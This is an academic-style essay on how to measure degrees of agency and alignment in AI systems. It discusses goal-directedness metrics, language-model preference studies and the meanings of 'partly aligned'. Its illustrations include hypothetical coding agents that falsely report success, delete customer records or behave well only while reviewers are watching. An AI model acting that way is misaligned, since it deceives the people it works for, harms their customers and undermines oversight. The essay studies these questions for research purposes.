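By contrast, Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, try to exclude everything that belongs to intelligence from their account of agency. They keep three dimensions. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. *Goal persistence* is how far it continues towards a goal when its first attempts fail. They suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure should persist in its goals but score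 low on the other two, while a research assistant could operate more independently. They propose reading each dimension from a model's internal activations and adjusting it with a slider, but this still needs testing. They don't claim that the three dimensions are sufficient.

| What varies | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chai and Railton | Boddy and Joseph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having and keeping goals | Goal-directedness | Only as level 0 of goal complexity | Goal-directedness | Preference rigidity, goal persistence |
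| Acting without outside control | Autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Independent operation |
| Affecting the world | Efficacy | Efficacy | – | – |
| Working out what to do | Planning | Goal complexity | Expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring | – |
| Representing and learning | Partly under autonomy | – | Representation, learning | – |
| Acting for reasons | Intentionality | – | Left to more sophisticated agency | – |
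| Range of tasks | – | Generality | – | – |

Autonomy is the only dimension that appears in some form on every list, and its meaning varies. The biggest disagreement is over ability. If a system mastered many more subjects, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would say it had gained agency, but Boddy and Joseph would say it had only become more intelligent.

### Why profiles give only a partial order

A ranking by dominance is a *partial order*, meaning it can leave some pairs unranked. We can try to rank those pairs by giving each dimension a weight and adding up the weighted scores, but the result depends on the weights.

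Suppose that the sheepdog scores 4 for autonomy and 1 for planning, and the coding agent scores 2 for autonomy and 4 for planning. These numbers are invented. Let $w$ be the weight on autonomy, between 0 and 1, and $1-w$ the weight on planning. The totals are

$$S_{\text{dog}} = 4w + (1-w), \qquad S_{\text{agent}} = 2w + 4(1-w).$$

The dog scores higher than the agent when $2w > 3(1-w)$, that is, when $w > 0.6$. With a weight of 0.7 on autonomy, the dog gets 3.1 and the agent 2.6. With equal weights, the dog gets 2.5 and the agent 3.

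The same thing happens whenever two systems are each ahead on one dimension. If A leads by $d_1$ on one and B leads by $d_2$ on the other, A ranks higher when the weight on A's dimension exceeds $d_2/(d_1+d_2)$. Because both leads are positive, this cut-off lies strictly between 0 and 1, so some weights favour A and others favour B. With more dimensions, we can rank a system above any other that doesn't dominate or equal it by putting nearly all the weight on a dimension where it leads. A system that dominates another ranks higher under every set of positive weights. All positive weightings therefore agree on which of two systems ranks higher only when one dominates the other.

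Adding scores also treats the step from level 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. The levels put systems in order, but nothing shows that the steps are equal. If we relabel the coding agent's planning score as 2 instead of 4, it is still above the dog's 1, but with equal weights the dog now scores higher overall, by 2.5 to 2. Relabelling that preserves the order on each dimension doesn't affect dominance.

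Profiles with more dimensions also tend to leave more pairs of systems unranked. If scores on $n$ dimensions were independent and there were no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominated the other would be $2^{1-n}$, which is one in four for three dimensions and one in 64 for seven. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the actual chance is higher, but adding dimensions without removing any can never make an unranked pair ranked.

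### Whether any weighting is the right one

Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how one divides the list. Working out what to do counts for one fifth of the total on Dung's list and three sevenths on Chai and Railton's, because Chai and Railton split it into three capacities.

Another idea is to derive the weight of each dimension from data. Psychologists extract a general factor of intelligence from the correlations between people's scores on different tests, and a researcher could look for a general factor of agency in the same way. The result would depend on which systems the researcher sampled. As Dung points out, every living thing has at least minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so these dimensions do little to distinguish animals from one another, while AI systems differ widely on them. A factor derived from animals would therefore give these dimensions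 less weight than one derived from AI systems.

Under Dung's zero condition, a system needs some goal-directedness to be an agent at all. It doesn't follow that a little more goal-directedness outweighs a lot more planning.

A purpose can supply weights more easily. Boddy and Joseph suggest that insurers might price policies for AI agents. Such an insurer would have good reason to weight efficacy heavily, because an agent that can't affect anything will generate few claims. A psychologist comparing birds might care mostly about planning. Dung defends his list by its usefulness, but leaves open whether usefulness is the whole point or is evidence about what agency really is. If it is the whole point, we should expect to choose weights for a purpose. If agency has a nature of its own, one weighting might still be correct, but none of the four accounts argues for one. The nature of agency may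 also leave some pairs of agents unranked, as seems to be true of fitness.

This doesn't make every comparison of non-dominating systems arbitrary. Treating the levels as evenly spaced, Waymo's total differs from Claude 3.5's by

$$S_{\text{Waymo}} - S_{\text{Claude 3.5}} = w_{\text{autonomy}} + w_{\text{efficacy}} - w_{\text{generality}}.$$

Anyone who thinks no dimension deserves more than twice the weight of another must rank Waymo level or ahead. People can disagree about the exact weights and still agree on many rankings. But the proportional view needs more than a ranking, because its verdict depends on *how much* of an agent a system is. On these accounts, that amount depends on the chosen weights.

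### Capacities and circumstances

Some of these dimensions seem to describe a system's situation more than the system itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and environment. If an engineer disconnects the coding agent's terminal, the agent's efficacy drops sharply, though the model would make the same decisions as before.

Dung accepts the same result for some humans. He says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can't move but can communicate with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, though they score high on the other dimensions. He adds that this isn't true of paraplegics, who have many other ways to affect their surroundings. Many people would say instead that a person with locked-in syndrome is as much of an agent as ever but has lost the means to act.

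A defender of efficacy can reply that the objection is about the wrong system. If the agent is the model together with its scaffold and tools, the terminal is part of the agent, as hands are part of a person. Removing it leaves a different and less capable system, rather than the same agent in a worse situation. This fits how people use such products, since they give coding jobs to a model with tools and not to a bare model.

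The reply works for tools but not for everything in the efficacy matrix. Suppose an engineer moves the coding agent, with all its tools, from a simulated copy of the database to the live one. If we class the live database as physical, the agent's efficacy rises from 2 to 4. The agent can do exactly what it could do before, but its actions now matter more to other people. That difference is useful for regulators to track, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a guide to risk, but it is odd to say that the move made the system more of an agent. Autonomy is similarly ambiguous, since a system may need approval either because it can't make a decision alone or because its principal won't let it.

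Boddy and Joseph largely avoid the problem by looking for agency in the model's internal activations, but their approach leaves out efficacy. It seems better to keep efficacy and split it in two, so that the agent's profile covers how much it can change with the tools it has, and a separate risk assessment covers how much harm those changes could do.

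## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Dung holds that goal-directedness is the one dimension of agency that every agent needs, and that a system has a goal if ascribing it helps us predict what the system does. Researchers have formalized this idea by measuring how much the ascription helps.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

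To calculate it, we list the system's options and write down a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the supposed goal. We also need to know what a system with that goal would do. A perfect optimiser would always take the best option, but a system can pursue a goal and be bad at it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of models, one for each level of success that a system could have. Each model is as random as it can be at its level of success, so it assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and the system's competence. For a single decision, the model chooses option $d$ in situation $s$ with probability

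$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\, s]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]$ is the expected utility of the option. When $\beta$ is 0, all options are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the model settles on the best option, and a negative $\beta$ describes a system that works against the goal. MEG uses whichever $\beta$ best fits the system's actual behaviour $\pi$:

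$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, each with its situation $s_D$ and its number of options $n_D$. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a random guess does. With several decisions, the model also includes later consequences. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

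Suppose a thermostat can switch the heating on or off, and 95% of the time it picks the action that brings the room back towards 20 degrees. The best-fitting model does the same, so the score is

$$1 + 0.95 \log_2 0.95 + 0.05 \log_2 0.05 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}.$$

A thermostat that never made a mistake would score 1 bit, and one that switched at random would score 0. The calculation treats the 5% of mistakes as noise, although one could split them into consistent and random errors. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. The mouse scores about 0.28 bits, or 0.19 with the natural logarithms they use.

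### How options and goals change the score

A player with 30 legal moves could score up to $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits for one move, if a single move is best and the player always finds it. A weaker player who finds it 60% of the time, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from the other 29, scores about 2.0 bits. That is more than the thermostat's 0.71 bits, but only 41% of the player's maximum, compared with 71% for the thermostat. Which of them is more goal-directed depends on whether we divide each score by its maximum.

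Scores also add up over decisions, so three decisions by the thermostat outscore one by the weaker player. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting randomly. That evidence should grow as decisions accumulate, but running for longer doesn't make a thermostat more of an agent.

The score depends just as much on the assumed goal. If the room is too cold half the time, the same thermostat scores zero for the goal of saving gas, because it turns the heating on as often as a coin toss would. A thermostat whose sensor reads six degrees too low scores as highly for the goal of 26 degrees as a working one does for 20, so in a sense it pursues 26 degrees. A thermostat wired backwards, which moves the room away from 20 degrees 95% of the time, also scores 0.71 for the goal of 20 degrees. MacDermott and colleagues note that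 one could make such scores negative, but their measure ignores whether a system moves towards the goal or away from it. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system does what anyone wants.

If we don't know the goal, we can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. The class has to leave out functions of the system's own actions. Otherwise, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

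MEG also cannot always separate ends from means. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must score at least as highly for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. Identifying a system's ultimate aims would therefore require other evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, MEG, on a small grid where a simulated agent had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. A perfect agent's score also fell when they enlarged the target area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal. Calculating MEG requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, so we couldn't calculate it from a coding agent's logs alone.

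### Agents and devices

A random guess is easy to beat. The rule "if the room is cold, heat it" predicts a thermostat much better than chance does, without mentioning a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier proposed a test that compares goals with rules of this kind. A *device*, in their sense, responds to its inputs according to a rule. An *agent* pursues a goal, with some rate of error. Starting with equal confidence in the two hypotheses, we apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

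$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

Each hypothesis averages over many possible rules or goals, usually giving more weight to simpler ones. The thermostat is a borderline case here too, because the rule and the goal are about equally simple. The part of AlphaGo that picks a move without looking ahead is purely reactive, but describing it as trying to win at Go is much simpler than listing its weights.

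Orseau and colleagues ran the test on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 250 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, the odds that it was an agent were about 98,000 to one. The inefficient path gave stronger evidence because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach. The test therefore measures how confident we should be that something is an agent, not its degree of agency. We could be nearly certain that a system is an agent of a very limited kind, so someone who holds the proportional view can't use this probability as the degree of agency.

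### Whether language models use their abilities

A language model might do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

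$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm and it builds one of 17 cm, it scores 0.67 (these numbers are invented). A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by doing its best.

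Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of one block, and simulated the tower it would build with the same accuracy in the full task. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers despite random errors and irrelevant text.

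Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

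The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and the order mostly held on a test of how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is decent evidence that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task, though it comes from one kind of environment. The models date from early 2025 or before and ran without scaffolds, so today's coding agents may score differently.

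The more important limitation for alignment is that the score measures only how strongly a system pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that goal instead. The score also doesn't distinguish an idle bookkeeper from an embezzling one, since both could get 0.5.

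Looking inside the model might help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests behaviour in altered environments and with several goals, and also uses *probes* to try to read relevant information from the model's internal states.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The measure doesn't try to separate ability from effort. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Boddy and Joseph object that benchmarks like this one conflate intelligence with agency. The time horizon is still a rough proxy for planning, because a long task usually requires a system to keep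 many steps in order. But a model can also fail a long task because it lacks some knowledge, and METR chooses the goals.

### Coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for goals that models already have. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and used each model's answers to fit a utility to each outcome. If a model's answers are coherent, these utilities should predict its choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

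The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

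Later work supports the finding about coherence. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) confirms on new sets of items that more capable models have more coherent preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of seven newer models' held-out choices.

Critics reply that the preferences depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models gave substantially different answers to the same survey questions when the researchers reversed the order of the options or changed the response format. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), the choice of prompt could activate or suppress simple preferences among cities, names and numbers.

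Mazeika and colleagues had checked for this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions and relabelled the options, and the rankings stayed highly correlated. Both sets of results could be right, because a change of wording can flip the choice between two similar cities without much changing a ranking that runs from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000.

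Context may be a bigger problem than wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B's preferences between countries, with 63,000 answers for each wording. Changing the context, for instance from a news article to a Reddit post, had far more effect than paraphrasing the question. A stable ranking may therefore describe the model only in a particular role.

A system could rank outcomes the same way in every context without pursuing a goal, just as a person can consistently prefer peace to war and do nothing about it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits utilities and then tests whether they affect behaviour, and its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". *AI Revealed Preferences* also cites research that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a model chooses rather than from what it says it would choose. The evidence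 that large models give coherent answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they act to bring about what they say they prefer.

### Agency relative to a frame

All these measures depend on choices by the person who uses them, such as which options to count and which goals to consider. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unavoidable, because we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments about what to count as the system, its actions, its goals and its adaptation. The paper divides Barandiaran and his co-authors' account of minimal agency into four conditions and argues that each requires such a commitment.

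We have to choose where to draw the boundary around the system. A thermostat could be the box on the wall, or the box together with the boiler. Whether the system counts as the source of its actions depends on which variables we choose for our causal model, and two plausible choices can give opposite answers.

Any behaviour fits some *goal*. We could say that a broken thermostat that always gives the same output has the goal of giving that output, and a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome fits all possible behaviour. So we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. *Adaptation* is also ambiguous. A thermostat acts differently in warm and cold rooms but always follows the same rule, so whether it adapts depends on whether we count changes in its output or only changes in its rule.

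Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof. They make a good case that we need to choose a frame, but a weaker one that the choice is arbitrary. They suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. By that standard, a frame in which the rock wants to convince us is a bad choice, because it doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from physics. The choice of boundary may also be less of a problem than it seems. The thermostat and the thermostat with its boiler are different systems, so they can have different amounts of agency. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that their argument also rests on the other three conditions.

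Agency can be relative and still come in degrees. Speed is relative to a frame, but a train still has a definite speed relative to the platform. We can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody has found a similar rule for agency. The thermostat and the weaker player swap ranks when we switch from total bits to the share of the maximum, so the claim that the player is more goal-directed is true or false only once we specify which score we mean.

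This is a bigger problem for the proportional view than for the threshold view. The proportional view depends on the exact amount of agency a system has, so its defenders have to justify one frame over the others even in clear cases. Defenders of the threshold view only need to know whether a system is above the threshold, and the bookkeeper will be above a modest threshold in any sensible frame.

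The purpose of a measurement can help justify a frame. An engineer who wants to know whether a coding agent will work around a restriction has good reason to include the scaffold in the system, count its commands as options and treat finishing the task as the candidate goal. A company wanting to avoid responsibility for the same product could draw the boundary around the bare model and count only words as its actions, which would make the product look much less like an agent. Evaluators should therefore choose a frame before they see the scores and use the same one for every system they compare.

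## What it means for a system to be aligned to a degree

A bookkeeper might keep her employer's accounts honestly all year but pad her own expenses. She is as much an agent as anyone, yet it seems natural to call her partly aligned with her employer. So alignment can apparently come in degrees even when a system is clearly an agent, though it is less clear what those degrees measure.

### Overlap between rankings

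Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, suggest that alignment is roughly the degree of overlap between two agents' rankings of outcomes. On this definition, A is maximally aligned with B if A wants only for B to get what B wants. They add that A can still fail B because it has a false belief or can't carry out the plan, so the definition is about A's motives.

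Askell and colleagues leave open what exactly "overlap" means. One way to fill the gap is *Kendall's rank correlation*, a standard statistic for comparing two rankings. We take every pair of outcomes and count how many pairs the two agents put in the same order and how many they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Identical rankings score 1 and exactly opposite rankings score −1.

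Suppose an engineer ranks the possible results of a coding job like this, from best to worst:

1. The agent finishes the job.
2. It stops and asks for help.
3. It leaves the job unfinished but reports success.
4. It permanently deletes the customers' records.

Four outcomes make six pairs. An agent that would rather ask for help than finish the job, but otherwise agrees with the engineer, scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. An agent that swaps only the worst two outcomes gets the same score. The first agent wastes some of the engineer's time, but the second would rather delete the customers' records than make a false report. An agent that makes both swaps scores (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

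We could weight each pair by how much the engineer cares about the difference. Suppose she values the four outcomes at 100, 90, 40 and −1,000. Swapping the best two then loses her 10 points each time the agent has to choose between them, and swapping the worst two loses her 1,040. But to set these weights we need to know how much she values each outcome as well as how she ranks them, and the weights leave out how often each choice comes up. An agent that swaps only the worst two still prefers asking for help to either of them, so it may do no harm for years as long as it can ask.

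The score also depends on which outcomes are listed, so someone could raise it by adding outcomes that the agent and the engineer rank the same way. If we add six outcomes that both place at the bottom in the same order, there are 45 pairs. A single swap then gives a score of 0.96 instead of 0.67, although the agent disagrees with the engineer only as much as before.

Kendall's measure is more helpful when a system has several principals. Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no AI can be maximally aligned with two different people, because any two people have some conflicting desires. We can work out how much the agent has to give up. Wherever two people put a pair of outcomes in opposite orders, an agent with its own ranking must disagree with one of them. If they differ on $k$ of $N$ pairs, the agent's scores with the two people satisfy

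$$\tau_1 + \tau_2 \le 2 - \frac{2k}{N}.$$

If two engineers differ on two of the six pairs, an agent's scores with them add up to at most 1.33. An agent could score 1 with one engineer and 0.33 with the other, or 0.67 with both. Which agent is better aligned depends on how much each engineer's wishes should count, which the formula doesn't determine.

The definition also assumes that both parties are agents. A score of 0 means an agent agrees with the engineer on exactly half the pairs. If a thermostat doesn't rank outcomes, it has no score for alignment with the householder, rather than a score of 0.

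### Five meanings of "partly aligned"

People who call a system partly aligned usually mean something more specific than overlap between rankings. The phrase can have at least five meanings, which the example of a coding agent can illustrate.

| What the degree measures | An agent that falls short |
|---|---|
| Share of goals | It writes code that works but ignores the engineer's wish for code that others can read |
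| Share of occasions | It respects the ban on the production database in 97 jobs out of 100 |
| Severity of failure | It makes mistakes that cost an hour to fix, but never worse ones |
| Range of conditions | It follows instructions in short jobs but not in long ones |
| Share of principals | It serves the engineer but not the customers whose records she keeps |

Which of two systems is better aligned can depend on whether we measure how often they fail or how severe their failures are. Suppose one coding agent adds unwanted comments in three jobs out of ten but never does anything worse. Another does exactly what the engineer asks in 999 jobs out of 1,000 and wipes a database table in the remaining one. The second agent is better aligned by share of occasions but much worse by severity, and most engineers would choose the first.

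The share of occasions on which a system behaves well is easy to confuse with the range of conditions under which it does. Suppose an agent behaves well whenever someone reviews its work and badly whenever nobody does. If reviewers check 99% of its jobs, it behaves well on 99% of occasions, but in only one of the two conditions. If the company then dismisses the reviewers, the share of occasions falls to zero, though the agent hasn't changed. The share of occasions therefore depends partly on how people use the system, while the range of conditions depends more on the system itself, although someone has to decide how to divide up the conditions.

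The share of goals an AI meets depends on how one divides them. Askell and colleagues call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. If these count as three separate goals, a model that is helpful and harmless but dishonest might seem two-thirds aligned. But they also argue that the criteria overlap. People value honesty, so a dishonest model fails to help them in one way. If failing to help someone is itself a harm, helpfulness and harmlessness are a single criterion. Counted that way, there is only one goal, and the dishonest model fails it. Askell and colleagues keep three criteria for practical reasons, which justifies reporting three results but gives little reason to treat each as a third of alignment.

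Serving a larger share of principals isn't always better. Askell and colleagues accept that a model that refuses to help someone build a bomb is to that extent unaligned with that person. Few people would want the model to become more aligned by helping.

None of the five meanings is about how well things turn out overall. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, reject the idea that collaborators are either aligned or not, and also argue that closer alignment needn't produce better work. A team that agrees on everything may settle too early on a mediocre solution, when arguing might have led it to explore more options and find a better one. This claim is plausible, though they derive it from a conceptual model rather than from data. It also applies to a single principal, since an agent that does exactly what a bad manager wants is well aligned with the manager but may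 still produce poor results.

### What graded results measure

Askell and colleagues tested alignment with a small set of conversations, measuring how often a model picked the better response. Putting a 4,600-word prompt with 14 invented conversations before each test improved the results significantly. But picking the better response also takes knowledge, so a model that tries to be honest and has false beliefs would do badly on this test, even though their definition of alignment doesn't count false beliefs against it.

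The figures from Tang and colleagues' study of coding agents show only how common each type of failure is among all failures, so they aren't degrees of alignment. To work out how often the agents failed, we would also need to know how many requests they handled well.

Developers can also report degrees of misalignment in a *system card*, the document released with a model. Suppose a developer has a second model grade 1,000 test conversations from 1 (no misaligned behaviour) to 10 (the worst kind) and publishes the average. A model with one conversation graded 10 and 999 graded 1 averages 1.009, and so does a model with nine graded 2 and 991 graded 1. The average combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly, so nine minor lapses count the same as one of the worst kind. The formula for "aligned agency" in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* has a similar problem, because it adds up the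 severity of violations over a whole run. A developer could avoid the problem with averages by publishing how many conversations got each grade, or at least the worst grade alongside the average.

The average score also depends on which conversations are tested. If most are short chats, the average is weak evidence of how the system behaves in long coding jobs, so a reader who cares about alignment across a range of conditions needs separate scores for each type of task.

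A *risk level*, such as "low" or "high", is a different kind of grade. It is closest to severity, but it normally depends on what a system can do and what would stop it, as well as on what it is trying to do. Askell and colleagues make a related distinction between aligned systems and *secure* ones, which have safeguards that limit the harm they can do even if they are not fully aligned. Disconnecting a coding agent's terminal would lower the risk without changing the agent's aims. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a new model is better aligned than the old one but more dangerous.

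### Whether alignment is always partial

Better statistics may not be enough to measure how misaligned a system is. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it is impossible in principle to measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex goals. He starts from the principal-agent framework in economics, which studies what can go wrong when one party delegates work to another.

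On LaCroix's account, misalignment can arise along three axes. The *objectives* axis concerns how well a system's formal objective captures what its principal wants, the *information* axis how well the principal can observe and check what the system does, and the *principals* axis whose interests the system serves. One of his examples, software that predicts where crimes will happen, goes wrong on all three. Its stated purpose is to reduce crime, but it is trained on arrest records, which mostly show where the police already patrol. It then directs more police to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests. Residents bear the consequences but have little access to the system and little power to correct it.

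LaCroix concludes that alignment is "always relative and always partial". It is certainly relative to a principal, but that doesn't make it partial, since a system could be fully aligned with one engineer and badly aligned with her customers. To show that it is partial, he also claims that no formal objective fully captures a complex goal and that a widely used system affects people whose values conflict. Both claims seem right for a general-purpose chatbot. They are less convincing for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. LaCroix himself says that narrow systems like this lend themselves to alignment without qualification, so "always partial" is too strong even on his own account.

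The information axis doesn't fit well with degrees of alignment. LaCroix holds that a system with a perfect objective can still fail to be aligned because nobody can effectively monitor its outputs. But auditing an honest bookkeeper doesn't make her more honest; it only helps her employer tell that she is. It would be clearer to say that poor information is a serious problem because it makes misalignment harder to detect and correct.

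His argument against measurement is that a benchmark for alignment needs a formal statement of the true goal. If we had that statement, we could give it to the system as its objective, and there would be no gap between the objective and the goal to measure. For complex goals we don't have such a statement, so any benchmark uses a stand-in for the goal, just as the system does.

This shows that we can't expect an exact measure, but it doesn't rule out rough ones. People can often recognise a failure without being able to write down a formula for success. The engineer knows that deleting the table was a worse fault than leaving an untidy comment, and comparisons like this are enough to rank many systems. A rough measure can be good enough for comparing two systems but not for training them, because training pushes a system to exploit whatever the measure leaves out. LaCroix is more convincing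 when he says that every benchmark involves a judgment about which errors matter and to whom.

Some alignment researchers think there is a fairly sharp difference between systems that pursue human values and systems that don't. They accept that human values are blurry at the edges, but still consider them a real target, just as a mountain is real without having an exact boundary. A climber on a poor route is still heading for the summit, while someone walking elsewhere isn't heading there at all. Similarly, a system could have an imperfect picture of what people want and still be trying to improve that picture and act on it. On this view, the system would already be aligned, and only its knowledge would be a matter of degree.

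This view is close to Christiano's intent alignment. It also suggests how people could mistake uncertainty for a degree of alignment. If the difference between aligned and unaligned systems is sharp, better training methods might steadily raise the chance of producing an aligned system. "90% aligned" could then only mean that we are 90% confident the system is aligned.

There may be no single correct target for a system to be aligned with. People want incompatible things at different times, and they change their minds depending on how a question is put. Several accounts of what one person values could be equally good, in which case a system that pursues one of them isn't clearly right or wrong. A system can also have several aims, as the bookkeeper does when she wants accurate accounts and free lunches. The sharp view works best for a system with one overriding aim. It is unclear whether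 today's language models have one, since their apparent preferences can change with the context.

LaCroix and the defenders of a sharp difference are partly talking about different things. LaCroix asks whether a system serves everyone it affects and whether those people can check it, while the defenders ask what the system is trying to do. The two sides do disagree about whether human values are a single thing that a system could try to serve. But someone could agree with LaCroix that they aren't and still think that a system either is or isn't trying to do what one particular engineer wants.

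### "Straight", "bent" and "tall"

When LaCroix calls alignment a matter of degree "rather than an absolute state", he assumes that it can't be both. Linguists have found that many words describe properties that are both. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, sort *gradable adjectives* (those we can use in comparisons) by where on the scale the plain adjective starts to apply.

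The standard for "tall" depends on the comparison. A man can be tall for a jockey but short for a basketball player, and there is no greatest possible height. "Straight" has a maximum standard, because strictly speaking a rod is straight only if it has no bend, while "bent" has a minimum standard, because any bend is enough. Rods can still be more or less straight, so straightness comes in degrees even though it has an absolute standard.

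Kennedy and McNally classify adjectives by which modifiers they accept and what their comparisons imply. The table applies similar tests to "aligned" and "misaligned". The entries in the last two rows are judgments about how the phrases sound, which readers can check for themselves.

| Adjective | With "completely" | With "slightly" | "X is more … than Y" implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | Odd | Odd | Nothing about whether either is tall |
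| Straight | Natural | Odd | Y is not straight |
| Bent | Odd | Natural | X is bent |
| Aligned | Natural | Odd | Y is not completely aligned |
| Misaligned | Natural, but it seems to mean "very" | Natural | X is misaligned |

"Aligned" behaves like "straight", and "misaligned" behaves like "bent". The only apparent exception is "completely misaligned". Kennedy and McNally point out that "completely" sometimes just means "very", and that we can tell when it does by asking whether there is room for more. "This model is completely misaligned, and the next one was even worse" sounds fine, but "This model is completely aligned, and the next one was even more aligned" sounds like a mistake.

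"Aligned" also comes from a verb, and Kennedy and McNally found that the scale of such an adjective tends to follow the action the verb describes. Teeth can be fully straightened because straightening them has a natural end, but "completely admired" sounds odd because admiring someone has none. "Completely aligned" sounds normal, though we might expect it to sound odd if aligning an AI system is a continuing process of negotiation and correction, as LaCroix believes. This is slight evidence that most people think of alignment as something one could finish, but they may be wrong about AI systems.

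The same adjective can have more than one scale. Kennedy and McNally note that a "much admired" person may have many admirers or have had them for a long time, and that a "much talked about" programme may come up often. With words for emotions, "much" can also mean intensely, as when a single person despises a neighbour with a passion. The five meanings of "partly aligned" are an ordinary example, and some of them correspond to number of people, number of occasions and intensity. Context usually shows which meaning a speaker intends in conversation, but anyone who publishes a score has to state which one it measures.

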